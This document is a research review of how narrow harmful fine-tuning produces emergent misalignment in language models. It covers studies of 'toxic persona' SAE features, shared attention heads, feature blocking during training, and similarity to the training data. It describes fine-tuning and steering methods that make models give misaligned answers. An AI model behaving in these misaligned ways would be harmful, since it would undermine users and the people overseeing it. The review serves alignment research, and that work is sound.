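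Most later studies have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

The original model gives almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning causes nearly all of the misalignment seen afterwards. But the harmful content may not cause all of it. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, similar to the rates that some harmful datasets produce. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor surface properties of the training data strongly affected the results. The term "misalignment" may also cover several effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared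 eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in nine domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They compared the copies with the original using an SAE with 2.1 million features:

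1. Run the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and measure how much each feature's average activation changed.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add a multiple of each feature's vector to the original model's activations, which is called steering. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Subtract the same vectors in the misaligned models and see whether their answers improve.

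Of the ten remaining features, the strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona vector made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

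Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss because it makes that advice more likely. It also makes bad answers on other subjects more likely. If so, the source task strengthens a function that the model already had rather than creating a new one.

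Steering shows that the feature can produce misaligned answers, but not how heavily the fine-tuned models rely on it. Antverg and Belinkov's large shifts to neurons have the same limitation. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector could also suppress misalignment that had another cause. Resetting the feature to its original value on each prompt would be a fairer test.

The most useful result came from mixing correct and incorrect training answers. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health and 75% for code. The feature can therefore give an early warning, although its false alarm rate is unknown.

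### Which features change in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on medical, legal or security questions, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful ones. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers then subtracted each feature's average activation in the good copy from its average in the harmful one, which removes changes that come from the subject matter alone.

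Only 7% to 27% of the features showed any shift, and a few of them accounted for most of the total change. Fine-tuning may also have affected other features without the researchers detecting it, because they measured the shifts on 44 prompts, and a feature that is inactive on all 44 can't show one. SAE features are rarely active, so many of those that showed no shift may have been inactive on every prompt.

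Most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers picked 126 whose descriptions suggested one, and 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, no single feature exceeded 16%, less than any harmful fine-tune of that model produced. Steering features chosen at random from those that shifted furthest had almost no effect.

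The size of a feature's shift didn't predict the effect of steering it, just as large activation changes didn't reliably identify important neurons in earlier studies. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't restore alignment across domains. A feature can evidently be enough to cause misalignment without being the one a misaligned model relies on.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activate these features, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But for the three features they followed up, human-written documents never raised misalignment above 4.6%, and many answers became incoherent. Making a persona feature more active during training is therefore not always enough to change behaviour.

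### The same locations in different fine-tunes

Researchers can find a misalignment direction without an SAE by subtracting a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this in 2025 for models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. An intervention based on one model's direction could also suppress misalignment in another.

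Two models could have similar misalignment directions but produce them with different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

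Three of the five top-ranked heads were the same in all three models. Random sets of five from the 368 candidates would almost never share even one head. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, but even random sets of five from those six layers would share only about 0.01 heads on average.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads matter by replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

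| Fine-tuned on | Intact model | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, replacing them removed less than half of the misalignment, and replacing random heads also reduced it slightly. These results come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

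The three shared heads may not have the same function in every fine-tuned model. To test whether they do, the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model (the donor) into another and measured each model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. They then calculated how much of the preference lost with the original model's outputs was restored by the donor's. Sun and colleagues used a similar recovery score for copied weights.

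The financial model's average preference was 0.013 when the model was intact, −0.107 with the original model's head outputs and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical model's head outputs therefore restored 0.070 of the lost 0.120, or 58%. Averaged prompt by prompt, the recovery was 59% for this pair and between 83% and 119% for the other five.

So the heads are partly interchangeable, which is stronger evidence of a shared function than their location alone. But recovery on individual prompts ranged from 2% to 273%, and the medical model had written all the answers used in the comparison. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the three heads may only pass on a signal that other components create, and those components could differ between models. Haseeb and Tahir accept that their results don't establish identical computations.

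All three models also started from the same weights and random seed. If these heads carry changes in tone or character generally, they would rank highly after many kinds of fine-tuning. Replacing the medical model's top five heads hardly affected the preferences of a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, which suggests that the heads' role is somewhat specific. Running the full ranking on a model fine-tuned to be unusually cheerful, for example, would test this better.

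### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Replacing heads and steering both intervene on a finished model, so they can't show that misalignment spread through those components during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by stopping some features from growing. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice and chose 20 SAE features that could both cause and suppress misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

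total loss = task loss + λ Σ max(z − z₀, 0)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 1, raising z to 3 adds 4λ to the loss, while lowering it to 0.5 adds nothing. For features whose activations drop in misaligned models, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model on bad data from six other domains, including vulnerable code. Misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the model's success at the narrow task fell by only 4%. Penalising random features didn't work. This experiment comes much closer to explaining transfer than most studies in this field do, because it changes particular components during source training and measures the effect on unrelated prompts.

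With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could also steer the model, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. The model therefore usually became misaligned through the original features but could also do so through others, which a short experiment would have missed.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf chose which activation directions to block by running Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activation between the two runs gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to the original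 model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. Removing the directions may have prevented it from representing a reckless speaker, which would leave no bad behaviour to generalise. BLOCK-EM mostly avoids this problem. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so the directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it.

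### Single neurons

No study appears to have traced emergent misalignment to single MLP neurons. The closest work concerns individual weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, much as the legal study scored neurons. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make those answers less likely. Before fine-tuning, the researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing those that matter for ordinary tasks. The models could still learn the narrow behaviour, but it spread less to other domains. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one domain also reduced the spread from another.

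This resembles the experiment of resetting chosen neurons before fine-tuning, but a neuron has thousands of weights, so removing a few may barely affect it. An obvious next step would be to count how many of the chosen weights belong to the same neurons.

### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which fine-tuning has the largest effect on prompts that resemble the training prompts. In their view, explaining it requires no general evil persona or direction. They measured resemblance in each model before fine-tuning, as the cosine distance between a test prompt's activations and the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored the models' answers to 822 prompts for "evilness".

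Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. But Li and colleagues first sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation is random, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 corresponds to only about −0.23 across single prompts. They also report the result from the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern held in many layers.

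Another difficulty is that some prompts, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than others, such as requests to translate a sentence. In the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, which could account for part of the correlation between distance and harm. For insecure code, open-ended prompts didn't tend to be closer, but distance still predicted harm.

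Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated similarity of topic from similarity of task. They fine-tuned a model on each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. They found the same pattern in a small model trained on artificial data, where they could control both similarities directly. However, fine-tuning on good answers restored alignment almost regardless of the task, which similarity alone doesn't explain.

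Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used activations from before fine-tuning. They described each test prompt by its activations along 150 random directions and fitted a model to predict the fine-tuned model's alignment scores from them. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Because the directions were random, the result doesn't single out any component. The fit may also partly reflect how much room each question leaves for a harmful answer.

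### Does a shared direction exist?

Li and colleagues also challenge the finding of a common direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found different directions for different domains in a related effect, in which the training answers are harmless.

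Haseeb and Tahir found the shared attention heads using only advice datasets, so the heads might recur because the three datasets have the same format. Finding the same heads in a model fine-tuned on insecure code would be much stronger evidence of a general mechanism.

There appears to be no published reply to Li and colleagues, but the BLOCK-EM results count against their strongest claim. Blocking features chosen using financial advice data also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on vulnerable code. The toxic persona feature was also active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. Models fine-tuned on different datasets may share some features even if their average directions differ, since the averages also include differences in style and subject.

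Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation by comparing fine-tuning with instructions. When they told the original models to act evil, distance did not consistently predict harm. The correlation averaged −0.08, ranging from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, compared with an average of −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But an instruction may activate a persona on every prompt, while fine-tuning may activate the same persona mainly on prompts similar to its training data. The comparison therefore shows that the two methods have different effects, but doesn't rule out a shared persona feature.

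### Prediction and redescription

Calling a feature a "toxic persona" because it makes a model toxic adds little to the observation that the model is toxic. The persona account becomes predictive when researchers choose the features first and then test them on something new. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this by reusing the financial features in other domains, and Nadaf did it by choosing directions before fine-tuning. The early rise of the toxic persona feature is also a prediction, but it is less well tested. Researchers have not yet used the shared heads to predict anything about a new fine-tune. They could do so by replacing the same three heads in a fourth model without repeating the search.

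Researchers can compute distance before fine-tuning and use it to predict where a change in behaviour will spread, but not what the change will be. Li and colleagues compute it from the training prompts alone, so good and harmful answers to the same medical questions would give the same distances. Zhang and colleagues' method predicts a fine-tuned model's scores on new questions, but only after researchers have scored that model on other questions.

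Both kinds of explanation could be right: persona features may produce the harmful behaviour, while a prompt's similarity to the training data determines how strongly it activates them. One could test this by fine-tuning a model with and without BLOCK-EM and comparing the two versions' answers to prompts that are equally similar to the training data. If similar prompts from outside the training domain still get misaligned answers when BLOCK-EM keeps the features from growing, similarity must be acting through something else.
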